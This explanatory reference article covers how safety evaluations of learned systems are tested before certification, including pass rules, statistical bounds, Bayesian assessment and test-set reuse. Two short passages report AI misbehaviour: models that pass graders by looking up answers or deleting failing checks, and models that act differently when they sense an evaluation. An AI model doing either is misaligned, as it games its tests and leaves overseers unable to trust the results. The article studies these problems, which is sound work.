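# How the evaluation of a learned system is itself tested before safety certification

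## Certification of learned systems and the parts of an evaluation

A learned system gets its behaviour from training on data rather than from rules written by a programmer. Examples include chatbots and programs that detect obstacles in camera images. Before such a system is used in an aircraft, a car or a hospital, someone usually has to show that it is safe enough, largely by testing it. But a test may give different results for the same system on different days, or give the same wrong result every time. The test therefore has to be checked separately from the system, before anyone issues a certificate based on its result.

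### What a certificate is and who gives it

Tambon, Laberge and colleagues (2021), in *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?*, describe certification as a procedure in which a third party gives written assurance that a product, process or service meets specified requirements. *Conformity assessment* (2020), published by ISO and IEC, the two international bodies that write most technical standards, defines a third party as independent of whoever provides the product and having no interest in the product as a user. To certify a product, someone states the requirements, someone tests or inspects the product against them, and someone reviews the findings, decides whether the product meets the requirements, and issues a statement.

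That statement is called a declaration if the maker issues it for its own product, and a certification only if a third party issues it. A table in StandardsPortal's *conformity assessment approaches* shows that a manufacturer may test and inspect its own product, but the manufacturer's entry under "certification" is "N/A". Work by a consultant whom the manufacturer hires and controls does not qualify as certification either, because ISO/IEC counts it as the manufacturer's own.

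A developer's decision to release a system falls on the manufacturer's side of that table. The developer may run the same tests as a certifier, and run them well, but it also chooses the requirements, can change them, and gains if the system passes. A certifier has less to gain, but NIST, the US standards institute, points out that independent assessors also have a financial interest in the assessment itself.

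A certificate also means less than people tend to assume. It carries no legal guarantee by itself, according to the ISO/IEC wording that Gaia-X's *Attestation* reproduces, and it doesn't have to concern a product. IAF's *What is certification?* (2021) gives the example of ISO 9001, which certifies how a company manages quality. A company can hold a valid ISO 9001 certificate even if nobody has measured how often its detector misses a pedestrian.

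The certifier varies by industry. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) approve aircraft and their equipment. European railways use an independent safety assessor, whose opinion the certification authority relies on. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) reports that individual car equipment is not certified, but that a new vehicle model has to meet national and international norms and makers voluntarily adopt further industry standards. Delseny and colleagues, who mostly come from those three industries, use "certification" broadly, to include assurance with no outside authority. This makes industries easier to compare, but it obscures whether the people who profit from a pass also set the criteria for passing.

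### Why testing carries more of the weight

Testing is only part of the case for certifying ordinary aircraft software. The standard for such software, DO-178C, also requires developers to trace every requirement to the code and the code back to the requirements, so an engineer can name the requirement that any line of code serves. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) credits this discipline for the absence of any known commercial aircraft crash caused by a failure in software developed and certified under the standard.

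A neural network is a large mathematical function whose adjustable numbers, called weights, are set by training. Nobody can tell by reading a weight which requirement it serves, and this breaks the chain of traceability. Testers of ordinary software also measure coverage, the share of the code that their tests have exercised, because unexercised code may hide a fault. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every neuron in a neural network takes some part in processing every input. A single test case can therefore reach 100% coverage, so the figure no longer helps testers find where faults may be hidden.

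*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) quotes an earlier aviation study that describes the same difficulty, calling the link between requirements and implementation "statistical rather than deterministic". It then goes further and treats the output of learned systems as non-deterministic by design, so that repeating a test cannot confirm unambiguous behaviour. That is right for a language model that picks its words partly at random, but it seems overstated for an image network with frozen weights, and Bezzecchi and colleagues insist that the outputs are neither random nor unpredictable. A frozen network will most likely give the same output each time it is shown the same image, but nobody can tell by inspecting the network what it will do with an untested image.

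So people test the system on images. Mathematical proof can replace some of this testing, but not much of it yet. EASA's *MLEAP Final Report* (2024) finds that most of the properties engineers can currently verify are local, meaning that they hold near particular inputs but not across every input the system may receive. Airbus Protect, LNE and Numalis wrote the report for EASA, and it does not represent the agency's views.

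That leaves a gap, which ISO/IEC's vocabulary describes by distinguishing verification from validation. Verification can confirm that a claim about past events or results is true, while validation can confirm that a claim about an intended future use is plausible. A test score is a past result and a safety certificate is a claim about future use, so evaluations go wrong in the inference from one to the other.

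### The parts of an evaluation

In an invented example, a camera system on a vehicle reports obstacles in the vehicle's path and is required to miss at most 2% of them. This requirement applies within the system's operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions in which it should work, such as paved roads in daylight. A tester runs the system on 1,000 images, each showing one obstacle, and compares the share it misses with the 2% limit to reach a verdict of pass or fail.

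The pass or fail verdict on a learned system compares a score with a threshold, but it depends on the entire evaluation procedure: test data, reference answers, run settings, a grader, a metric, the threshold and an analysis. Someone chose each part, and a different choice might have turned a pass into a fail.

The 1,000 images should form a held-out test set, meaning data that played no part in training or tuning. If the training data contains near-copies of them, such as neighbouring frames from one video, the detector may be recalling rather than detecting. The images should also be representative, which EASA's *Concept Paper* (2024) defines as having key characteristics distributed much as they are in the intended use. A thousand images from one clear morning fail that condition, however carefully they were taken. The MLEAP contractors identified more than fifteen factors that influence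 whether a data set is complete and representative, but none of the range of tools they tried could isolate even a subset of those factors. For now, an expert has to examine the tools' outputs and judge.

The reference answers come from people who marked where the obstacles are. Annotators will differ on whether a plastic bag or a tyre on the verge is an obstacle. It is worse when they agree and are wrong. If both the annotator and the detector miss a grey kerbstone in shadow, the evaluation does not count the miss. When nobody can list the correct answers beforehand, as with free text, people judge each output after seeing it. MLEAP counts this among the methods that rely on expert judgement and are therefore subjective.

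Run settings are easy to overlook because they seem routine. Bezzecchi and colleagues note that engineers train a network on powerful computers and then move it to limited hardware on board, which can introduce subtle discrepancies. When this happens, a test on the office machine is a test of a slightly different detector from the one on board. Language models have many more such settings. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance for outside evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of governments, lists the randomness of the output, the amount of reasoning the model may do, and the company that hosts it. The host matters because two hosts may serve the same model with materially different capabilities. Outputs vary even with the randomness setting at zero, for instance because of how the host batches requests.

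The grader decides whether each output is correct. For the detector, it is a short program that checks whether the reported position is within a set distance of the marked one. A person chooses that distance, and increasing it makes some misses count as correct. For language models, the grader is often another language model, known as a judge, and the Network wants evaluators to check a sample of its decisions against human ones. The Network also warns that people who have decided to automate grading drift towards measuring whatever a machine can score. A system under test may also pass the grader without doing the task. The Network's examples include models that look up the answers online or delete the checks their code was failing.

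The metric reduces the graded outputs to a number. MLEAP's aircraft-inspection case had a target of 95% accuracy in finding damage, and the contractors ask how the remaining 5% of errors are distributed. The same question applies to the 2% of obstacles that the detector misses. If those are all children in dark coats, the detector is dangerous, even though its score is the same as if the misses were spread evenly over all kinds of obstacle. The metric also depends on the rule for combining repeated attempts. One common rule for language models, pass@k, counts an item as solved if any of *k* attempts succeeds, which suits testing whether a model can do something at all but would be a very poor rule for a vehicle that gets only one look.

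ISO/IEC (2025), a draft standard on statistical tests of neural networks, requires developers to set and justify the threshold before the assessment. Developers who set no threshold at the outset may set one during design, taking into account the system's baseline performance. This is practical, but it allows them to move the threshold towards what the system can already do.

The last part is the analysis, in which evaluators decide which images to exclude as unreadable, whether to report results by subgroup, and how much uncertainty to attach to the figure. A measured miss rate just under 2% does not show that the true rate is under 2%, because the measured rate is an estimate from a sample. Errors in the analysis can lead to the wrong verdict even when the other six parts are sound.

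### Stability and robustness, of the model and of the test

Engineers already use "stability" and "robustness" for models, and they do not all mean the same thing. EASA's glossary gives stability of the model a formula:

‖x′ − x‖ < δ ⇒ ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ < ε

Here *x* is an input such as an image, *x′* is a slightly altered copy, *f* is the model, and δ and ε are positive numbers. If the two inputs differ by less than δ, their outputs differ by less than ε. The glossary has a separate entry for stability of the learning algorithm, which means that small changes to the training data do not produce a very different model. Robustness is the ability to maintain performance under all foreseeable conditions. For the learned component, EASA divides robustness into generalisation and robustness in adverse conditions, such as rare combinations of circumstances or inputs that an attacker has crafted.

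According to MLEAP, EASA ties stability to regular inputs and robustness to adverse ones, while ISO/IEC tends to put both under robustness. This slightly simplifies EASA's position, because the general definition of robustness in its glossary also covers ordinary conditions. It does fit the ISO/IEC draft, which calls for performance to hold "under any circumstances" and lists stability as one of several robustness properties. The draft is not yet a standard; ISO lists it as under development, with voting closed. For EASA, whether a detector's output holds when the light on the road dims slightly is a matter of stability, while whether it holds when a prankster projects a picture of a boulder onto the road is a matter of robustness. ISO/IEC would put both under robustness, so a supplier and a regulator could agree that a detector had passed its robustness tests but have different tests in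 mind.

Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) find that the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be robust but does not fully specify what robustness means or how to assess it. They argue that robustness depends on context and is not a fixed property of a system. If so, a reader can learn very little from the word "robustness" in a certificate until someone specifies the conditions.

All of these definitions concern the model. For evaluations, this reference uses its own working definitions of stability and robustness, which come from no standard. An evaluation is stable if it gives the same verdict when repeated with nothing relevant changed. It is robust if its verdict stays the same under defensible changes of method and it still finds the failures it ought to find. The first requirement for robustness has a precedent in chemistry. IUPAC's *ruggedness of a measurement procedure*,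 an entry in chemistry's official terminology, calls a procedure rugged or robust if it keeps performing acceptably under minor changes in operating conditions. The second requirement is necessary because a test that passes everything will give the same verdict under any change of method.

Two older terms from measurement apply to results, not verdicts. Repeatability is agreement between results when the same team repeats a test under the same conditions. Reproducibility is agreement when a different team, laboratory or set-up carries out the same test. Results can vary without changing the verdict, provided they stay well clear of the threshold. Near the threshold, a difference of a single image can change the verdict.

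Validity is whether a test measures what it is meant to measure, which the Network calls construct validity, and whether its results hold in real use, which it calls external validity. Language models pose an unusual problem for external validity, because a model may behave differently when something in the input suggests that it is being evaluated. A model may detect an evaluation even if its output doesn't mention it.

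A test and the model it evaluates don't necessarily share the same properties. Suppose a detector reports obstacles at every position in every image. In each of the 1,000 test images, one of the reported positions is close enough to the real obstacle to count as a detection, so the detector misses none and passes. Its output never changes, so it satisfies EASA's stability formula for any δ and ε, and any laboratory that repeats the test will get zero misses. The model is stable and the test is repeatable and reproducible, but the detector is worthless, because the test measures how readily it reports obstacles, not whether it can detect them. (A real specification would also limit false alarms; the example leaves them out for simplicity.) Likewise, a flawed test doesn't imply a flawed model. A detector that copes well with rain, glare and dirt on the lens can fail because the grader requires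 an unreasonably exact position. It can also pass on those images from one clear morning, and although that verdict is correct, the images are poor evidence for it.

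## Statistical theory: how much a test result can prove

The thousand test images are a sample of everything the detector's camera might see, and another thousand would have given a slightly different score. If testers draw the images at random from the conditions of use, they can calculate the range of likely scores without repeating the test. They can also calculate the chance that the same detector would pass one properly run test and fail another.

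### One detector under two pass rules

Suppose the detector's true miss rate is 1.5%, meaning that it would miss 15 obstacles in every thousand over an endless supply of images. Nobody knows this figure, but the requirement is 2%, so the detector deserves to pass. The number of misses in a test follows the binomial distribution, which also describes the number of heads in repeated tosses of a biased coin. The probability of exactly *k* misses in 1,000 images is

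P(k) = C(1000, k) × 0.015^k × 0.985^(1000 − k)

where C(1000, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* images out of 1,000.

The obvious rule is to pass any detector that misses at most 20 images, since 20 is 2% of 1,000. The probabilities of 0 to 20 misses add up to 91.9%, which is the detector's chance of passing. If two laboratories each test it on a fresh thousand images, the probability that one passes it and the other fails it is 2 × 0.919 × 0.081, or about 15%, even though neither has made a mistake and the detector hasn't changed.

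This rule also passes too many bad detectors. A detector with a true miss rate of exactly 2% passes 56% of the time, and one with a rate of 2.5%, which is over the limit, passes 18% of the time. If the maker of the 2.5% detector can retest it on new images after each failure, it has a 63% chance of passing at least once in five attempts.

A stricter rule requires evidence that the true miss rate is below 2%. The tester calculates a 95% upper confidence bound, which is the miss rate at which a result this good or better would occur only 5% of the time, and passes the detector if the bound is below 2%. The bound is 1.94% with 12 misses and 2.06% with 13, so a detector passes with at most 12. A detector exactly at the limit passes less than 4% of the time, but the detector with a 1.5% miss rate fails 73% of the time even though it meets the requirement. Two laboratories testing that detector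 would disagree 39% of the time, so the stricter rule gives less consistent results for it. A maker who wants a 95% chance of passing has to reduce the true miss rate to about 0.77%.

*Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025) describes how TÜV AUSTRIA, a testing and certification company, audits AI systems. The company takes the stricter approach of presuming that a system is inadequate until a statistical test rejects that presumption. In the paper's example, a classifier needs 90% accuracy and scores 94%. That score is not enough on 100 samples, because a system whose true accuracy is exactly 90% would score at least that well about 12% of the time. With 200 samples, the same score passes because that chance drops to about 3%.

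They add that nobody can control both errors at once, passing a bad system and failing a good one. That holds only for a fixed number of samples. With more images, both errors shrink:

| Images | Pass rule | Misses allowed | Detector at 1.5% passes | Detector at 2.5% passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | measured rate at most 2% | 20 | 92% | 18% |
| 1,000 | upper bound below 2% | 12 | 27% | 0.3% |
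| 5,000 | measured rate at most 2% | 100 | 99.8% | 1% |
| 5,000 | upper bound below 2% | 83 | 84% | under 0.1% |
| 10,000 | measured rate at most 2% | 200 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |
| 10,000 | upper bound below 2% | 176 | 98% | under 0.1% |

At 10,000 images the two rules nearly agree about both detectors. They would still disagree about a detector at 1.9%, and it would still get different verdicts from different laboratories. More data narrows the band of detectors with unstable verdicts, but some detector always sits inside it. With only 1,000 images to spend, whoever chooses the rule is also choosing who bears the errors: the public under the first rule, and makers of adequate detectors under the second. (All these figures also assume that the images are new to the developer, since repeated use of a test set makes scores look better than they are.)

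### Failures too rare to count

The best possible result is no misses at all. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper bound, which is very close to 3/*n* because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A clean run on 1,000 images shows that the miss rate is below about 0.3%, and a clean run on only 149 is enough to show that it is below 2%. (This is no bargain for the maker, since a 1.5% detector gets through 149 images without a miss only about 11% of the time.)

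The rule also gives the number of trials needed to support a claim. To show that failures are rarer than one in a million, someone needs three million trials without a failure. Showing that a miss rate is below 2% takes only 150 such trials, but the failure rates that regulators want from aircraft would take far too many to be practical.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) at NASA considered a system that may fail with probability 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour mission, which gives a mean time to failure of about 10¹⁰ hours. Testing one copy would take about 1.1 million years on average to produce the first failure. Testing ten copies at once would take about 114,000 years, and 10,000 copies would take 114 years. One failure is very weak evidence about a rate, so a proper test would take even longer.

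Butler and Finelli then examined the possible ways around this problem. One is to fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In one program from an earlier experiment, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to under 0.1% over six recorded stages of bug removal. Extrapolating from that trend, they found that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and that finding the last one alone would take 340,000 years of testing.

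Another option is to test faster than real time. If each test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing would be enough for a system that receives one input a month. But a flight control system receives ten or more inputs a second, so it has far more chances to fail in each mission.

If a system uses two separately written programs for redundancy, and each fails once in 100,000 cases, they will fail together only once in ten billion, provided their failures are independent. Nobody can observe enough joint failures to confirm that independence, so the figure depends on an untestable assumption. The same objection seems to apply to two neural networks, especially if their developers trained them on similar images.

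The target for cars is less extreme but still very demanding. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a study for the US research institute RAND, starts from the 2013 death rate on American roads, 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a self-driving fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. At 50% confidence, which the car industry sometimes accepts for components, about 64 million miles would be enough.

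The mileage above applies only to a fleet with a perfect record. A fleet that really is 20% safer than human drivers would have to drive about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating it at 95% confidence, which would take the same hundred cars roughly 500 years. A fleet that is 5% safer would need 215 billion miles. A larger fleet would need fewer years but the same number of miles. Rates of less severe events can be tested with far fewer miles. For example, 3.9 million miles without an injury would show that the injury rate is no worse than that of human drivers. Kalra and Paddock also point out that the human death rate changes, having fallen from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994, so the benchmark may be out of date by the time a fleet has driven enough miles.

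That testing alone cannot show very low failure rates before approval is a matter of arithmetic.

### Prior confidence in place of miles

The rule of three uses no information about the car except its mileage. Developers also verify parts of the design, run simulations and add backup systems before a car reaches the road. Bayesian inference can include this evidence. It starts from a prior, a probability distribution over the possible failure rates, and updates it with the test results. With few or no failures, though, the answer depends heavily on the prior, and an engineer who chooses a prior for convenience may assume far more than anyone knows.

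Conservative Bayesian inference doesn't require the assessor to specify a full prior distribution. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies a version of it to self-driving cars. The assessor's main belief is that the failure rate is, with probability θ, no higher than an engineering goal ε. The assessor also sets a lower limit on the failure rate any car could achieve. Infinitely many priors fit these beliefs. The method finds the one that gives the least confidence in the safety claim, given the test results, and reports that confidence.

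If the claim is that the failure rate is below *p* and the record has no failures, the worst prior puts probability θ on a failure rate of exactly ε, the goal, and the rest at a single point just above *p*, where a bad car is hardest to tell from a good one. Each mile without a failure slightly raises the odds that the car is good, and *n* such miles multiply those odds by about e^(n(p − ε)).

Zhao and colleagues set *p* to the human death rate and the goal, ε, to a rate 100 times lower. An assessor who is 90% sure that the car meets the goal starts at odds of 9 to 1 and needs odds of 19 to 1 to reach 95% confidence. The test miles therefore have to roughly double the odds, which takes 69 million miles, compared with RAND's 275 million. An assessor who is only 10% sure starts at odds of 1 to 9 and needs 476 million miles.

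An assessor who is already 95% confident before testing needs no test miles. In the favourable case, then, most of the confidence comes from the prior, and someone has to justify being 90% sure that an untried car is a hundred times safer than a human driver. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing that prior on backup systems simple enough to verify by conventional means, and on the record of similar systems. This is reasonable for a program that brings the car to a safe stop, but less so for the network that has to detect pedestrians. The Bayesian 95% also differs in meaning from RAND's, because it is a degree of belief about this car, while RAND's describes how often a bad car would pass the test.

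When failures occur, the method can require much more driving than RAND's approach. After 43 deaths, it needs 79 billion miles to support a claim that RAND's approach supports with about 5 billion. No amount of driving can support a claim that the failure rate is below ε, because the assessor stated no belief about rates that low. An assessor also can't use the same pessimistic prior for every purpose, because whether a prior is conservative depends on the observations, the statistical model and the claim (*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, 2025).

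Changes to the car also complicate the basic calculation, which assumes a constant failure rate. Zhao and colleagues consider a car that has driven 69 million miles without a death and then gets new software. If the assessor is 99% sure that the new version is no worse, the new version needs about 19 million more miles to support the same claim. If the assessor is only 80% sure, it needs 170 million, which is more than the old version needed from scratch. This is because the calculation for the old version started from a strong prior belief, while the one for the new version relies only on a comparison with the old.

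Later work uses the method to plan a gradual release. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a scheme in which operators limit exposure early on, and each period of safe driving supports a stronger prediction about the next. This makes the problem more manageable but does not eliminate it. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a system-safety mailing list, one of the researchers behind the 2020 study writes that "strong claims remain hard to prove" and that confidence afterwards depends heavily on confidence beforehand.

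### Variation between items and between runs

For a frozen image network, all the uncertainty in the score comes from the choice of images. A language model's varying answers add a second source. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the two. For a test with *n* items, each run *K* times,

Var(mean score) = item variance / n + run variance / (nK)

Item variance measures how much the model's expected score differs from one item to another. Run variance measures how much its result differs between runs of the same item, averaged over items. Testing more items reduces how much both add to the uncertainty in the average score, while running each item more times reduces only the part due to run variance.

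Miller works through a case in which the model's chance of success is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the items. The variance between items is then 1/12, and the average variance between runs of the same item is 1/6. With 1,000 items run once each, the standard error, the typical distance between the measured score and the true one, is about 1.6 percentage points. Running each item four times lowers it to 1.1 points, and more runs of the same items cannot lower it below 0.9. Running 4,000 different items once each takes the same number of runs and lowers it to 0.8.

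Adding new items would therefore be better than repeating runs if items cost nothing, but writing and checking a good test question is expensive. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) derive the best number of runs per item as the square root of (run variance × cost of an item) / (item variance × cost of a run). In Miller's case, if an item costs eight times as much as a run, the best number is four runs per item. On Zhou and colleagues' 99 programming problems, run variance was much smaller, and unlimited repetition would have narrowed the median model's confidence interval by only 14%.

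Miller advises against setting the model's randomness to zero as a shortcut for removing run variance. In a true-or-false version of the example, a model that always gives its more likely answer gets each item either always right or always wrong, so the item variance triples from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance for a single run stays the same, but the tester can no longer reduce it by repeating runs.

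Repeated runs help much more when comparing two systems than when scoring one, for instance to check that an update has not made a certified model worse. If both versions answer the same questions, a hard question lowers both scores and much of its effect cancels in the difference. Comparing question by question therefore removes most of the variance between questions before any runs are averaged. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, illustrates this with HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. A tester who treats the two scores as unrelated can detect only differences of about 11 percentage points or more. Comparing question by question and averaging over repeated runs lowers that to between 2 and 4 points.

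### Why related items count for less

The formula assumes that the items are independent. Suppose instead that the thousand road images come from 100 video clips, ten frames from each. A kerbstone that the detector misses in one frame it will probably miss in the next. If clips have equal size *m*, and ρ is the correlation between results within a clip, the effective number of images is

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

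With ρ at 0.5, the thousand images are worth about 182. With ρ at 1, they are worth 100, one for each clip.

Correlation between frames can make a pass rule much weaker than it looks. In the extreme case, the detector catches or misses all ten frames of a clip together. A rule that allows at most 12 missed frames then allows at most one missed clip in 100. A detector exactly at the limit, missing 2% of clips, passes 40% of the time, compared with 4% if its misses were independent from frame to frame. Even a perfect score can't show that a detector meets the 2% limit, because by the rule of three, 100 clean clips only show that the miss rate is below about 3%.

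The effect also appears in real test sets such as DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Miller found that allowing for the shared passages made the standard error about three times larger, giving the test the precision of roughly 1,000 independent questions. On another reading test, RACE-H, the increase was only 10%, so nobody can guess the size of the correction from the layout of the test.

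Repeated runs of the same problem are also related items. Zhou and colleagues ran each of their 99 problems five times. They found that treating the 495 results as independent gives an interval about half as wide as it should be for a claim about new problems, and about twice as wide as it should be for a claim about those 99 problems alone.

### NIST's statistical model

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, NIST AI 800-3, February 2026) calls the two claims in that last comparison benchmark accuracy and generalised accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed set of questions in a test, and generalised accuracy is performance on all the potential questions similar to them. The item variance stays in the formula when the claim is about generalised accuracy, but drops out when it is about benchmark accuracy, because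 that claim covers only the questions in the test.

If the obstacle detector misses 15 of the 1,000 images, its benchmark miss rate is exactly 1.5%, and a second run will give the same figure. Its generalised miss rate, on similar images outside the test set, could easily be 1% or 2%. A safety certificate concerns roads that are not in the test set, so it needs at least the generalised rate.

To estimate that figure, Keller and colleagues use generalised linear mixed models, a standard tool in other fields that few AI evaluators use. In a simple version, the analyst gives each AI model an ability and each question a difficulty, and writes

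log(p / (1 − p)) = ability − difficulty

where *p* is the chance of a correct answer. The logarithm keeps *p* between 0 and 1. The analyst treats the difficulties as random draws from a wider population of questions and estimates how widely they spread. That spread gives the variation between questions, and the inconsistency that remains when a model answers one question several times gives the variation within them. To get generalised accuracy, the analyst averages the predicted chance of success over the whole population of difficulties, including questions that nobody has written.

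The team tested mixed models on simulated data and on results from 22 language models that took GPQA-Diamond (a set of science questions), BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, the mixed models gave much the same estimates of generalised accuracy as simple averaging, with narrower confidence intervals. The usual method, which divides the standard deviation of the results by the square root of the number of questions, gave valid but wide intervals for generalised accuracy and needlessly wide ones for benchmark accuracy. Some pairs of models may differ significantly on the fixed questions but not on the wider population of questions, so a correct ranking on the test may remain unproven for that population.

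The split between sources of variation can also guide the next test. On two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one about simple tables and one about logical fallacies, a set of models averaged roughly 83%. On the table task they were more consistent on each question but varied more between questions. By Miller's formula, a tester who wants a more precise score should lean towards more questions for the table task and more runs for the fallacy task. In GPQA-Diamond, the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to the estimates of how hard the models found each question, so either people and models struggle with different questions or the labels are wrong.

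Mixed models give narrower intervals than averaging does, but they make more assumptions. NIST claims good results when the model is "well specified", and says that analysts can check some of the assumptions against the data. If those checks are weak, the wider interval from averaging may be the better choice for a safety verdict.

Besides items and runs, scores can also vary with the scaffold, the program that connects an AI agent (a language model that carries out tasks with software tools) to those tools. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed 22 agent benchmarks with a similar decomposition. They measured reliability as the share of variation in scores, from 0 to 1, that reflects lasting differences between the systems or models being ranked. Reliability was between 0.94 and 0.99 for complete systems, each a model with a fixed scaffold. For the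 underlying models it ranged from 0.15 to 0.84, because different models do better with different scaffolds. Adding any number of similar tasks would have raised the models' reliability by at most about 0.1, since more tasks do not average out an effect that comes from scaffolds. These results concern rankings, but they also matter for certification. Evidence from testing a model in one scaffold supports a certificate for that combination, and may be weak evidence about the same model in another scaffold.

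A tester can sample more scaffolds, but other choices, such as the scoring method, do not behave like random draws. A confidence interval from a single design does not include the uncertainty these choices create. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) points out that averaging within one design does not reduce the effect of these choices, and recommends reporting how the result varies with them.

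### Where the test cases come from

Every calculation so far assumes that the test cases come from the conditions of use, in the same proportions as in use. Generalisation bounds, formulas from learning theory for how much worse a system may do on new data than on its training data, usually rest on the same assumption. Statistical analysis of the scores cannot confirm this assumption, because the scores contain no information about cases that nobody collected.

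TÜV AUSTRIA's scheme tries to make the assumption explicit. Schweighofer and colleagues ask developers to describe how the system's inputs arise, what technical conditions those inputs must meet, and how a third party could draw independent samples from them. Their example is a system that looks for scratches on metal parts, of which 80% are blue and 20% red. If testers pick parts at random, a system can score 80% by getting every blue part right and every red part wrong. If they pick equal numbers of each colour, a score of 80% means the system got at least 60% of the red parts right. Both sampling methods are legitimate, but the resulting scores measure different things. The developers write their description in ordinary prose, and Schweighofer and colleagues accept that readers will interpret it in different ways. They therefore rely on how an "average informed user" would understand it,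 a standard borrowed from law.

For language models, it is hard even to define the population that a test samples. Zhou and colleagues took the most recent public problems from a programming website, and they call it an idealisation to treat these as a random sample of any wider set. Testing a chatbot with a thousand dangerous requests raises the same difficulty, because nobody has a list of the requests that people will make next year.

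A larger sample does not help when the test images don't represent the conditions of use. Suppose that a tenth of the obstacle detector's driving is in rain, that it misses 1% of obstacles in dry weather and 20% in rain, and that all the test images are dry. Its miss rate in use is 2.9%, well over the limit. Yet it passes the strict rule 79% of the time on 1,000 dry images and practically every time on 10,000. Any other laboratory that draws its images from the same dry days will get the same result.

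## Using the same test data more than once

A test set that represents the conditions of use can still lose its value if developers keep using it. Suppose the developers of the obstacle detector run it on the 1,000 images, find that it misses slightly too many obstacles, change the training and test again. They keep the changes that reduce the misses and drop the rest. Some of these changes make the detector better on any road, but others help only with these images, perhaps by making the detector more likely to report a tyre that appears in three of them. Both kinds improve the score. After enough rounds, the detector fits the quirks of the test set, and its score has improved more than its performance on the road.

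Developers who repeatedly revise a system based on its scores on the same test set can end up fitting the system to that set. This is called adaptive overfitting, and EASA warns that such iteration may invalidate a test set. It can happen without cheating, and even if the developers never see the test images, because the scores alone give them enough information to fit the system to the set.

### Picking the best of many attempts

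Scores can mislead even if the developers only pick a winner. Suppose they train 20 versions of the detector, each with a true miss rate of 2.5%, which is over the 2% limit, and suppose the versions' misses are independent of one another. Each version has an 18% chance of missing at most 20 of the 1,000 images, so there is a 98% chance that at least one of them passes. The best of the 20 will typically miss about 16 images, and its makers can truthfully report a measured miss rate of 1.6%. On a thousand new images it would miss about 25, because it was never any better than the other 19. The stricter rule, which allows 12 misses, holds up better, but with 100 such versions there is still a 25% chance that one passes. (Versions of one detector tend to miss the same images, which makes the effect smaller in practice.)

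A tester who knows in advance how many versions will be tested on the same data can correct for the added chance of a false pass by requiring stronger evidence for each version. The Bonferroni correction, for example, divides the acceptable chance of a false pass by the number of versions. Correction is much harder when each version depends on earlier scores, because the developer can then combine information from those scores.

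*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an extreme case in a competition where entrants guess hidden yes-or-no labels. An entrant submits sets of random guesses, keeps those that score above 50%, and takes their majority vote on each label. With 4,000 labels and 400 submissions, the vote would get about 57% right, while the best single submission would get about 52%. On new labels both would get 50%. With *k* submissions and *n* labels, the false gain from voting grows as √(k/n), while the false gain from picking the best submission grows only as √(log k / n).

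Ordinary good practice can have a similar effect. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), Dwork, Feldman and colleagues simulated an analyst with 10,000 training records and 10,000 held-out ones. Each record had 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no classifier could beat 50% on new data. The analyst selected attributes that correlated with the label in the training data, kept those whose correlation also appeared in the held-out data, and built a classifier from 500 of them. The classifier scored over 63% on the same held-out data.

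### Telling the developer less

According to the theory of adaptive data analysis, a tester can limit overfitting by limiting what the developer learns about the test set. If all the test results reported so far fit into *b* bits, they can lead the developer to at most 2^b different next versions of the system, and the tester can set a margin of error that covers all of them.

Dwork and colleagues' method, Thresholdout, gives the developer the training data but allows access to the held-out data only through a program. When the developer asks a question, such as how accurate a new version is, the program compares the answers from the two sets. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the held-out answer with random noise added. Otherwise, it returns the training answer. Once it has given a fixed number of held-out answers, it stops answering questions. The number of questions the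 developer can ask grows exponentially with the size of the held-out set, as long as few of them expose overfitting.

That guarantee requires a lot of data. For 100 questions and a budget of ten, the constants in the proof imply that about 55 million held-out cases are needed to keep every answer within five percentage points of the truth with 95% confidence. Dwork and colleagues don't intend those constants for direct use. Their simulation used looser settings and prevented the overfitting, but its answers could be off by up to four points, which is too much for a detector with a 2% limit. Scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, also tried Thresholdout on a fairly small test set. According to FDA's *Performance Evaluation Methods for Evolving Artificial Intelligence (AI)-Enabled Medical Devices*, it reduced the inflation in scores but made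 them more uncertain.

The Ladder, Blum and Hardt's method, compares each new score with the developer's best so far. If the new score is better by a set margin, the developer sees it, rounded. Otherwise the developer sees the old best again and learns only that the latest attempt was no clear improvement. A margin of two percentage points allows only about 50 improvements, however many attempts the developer makes.

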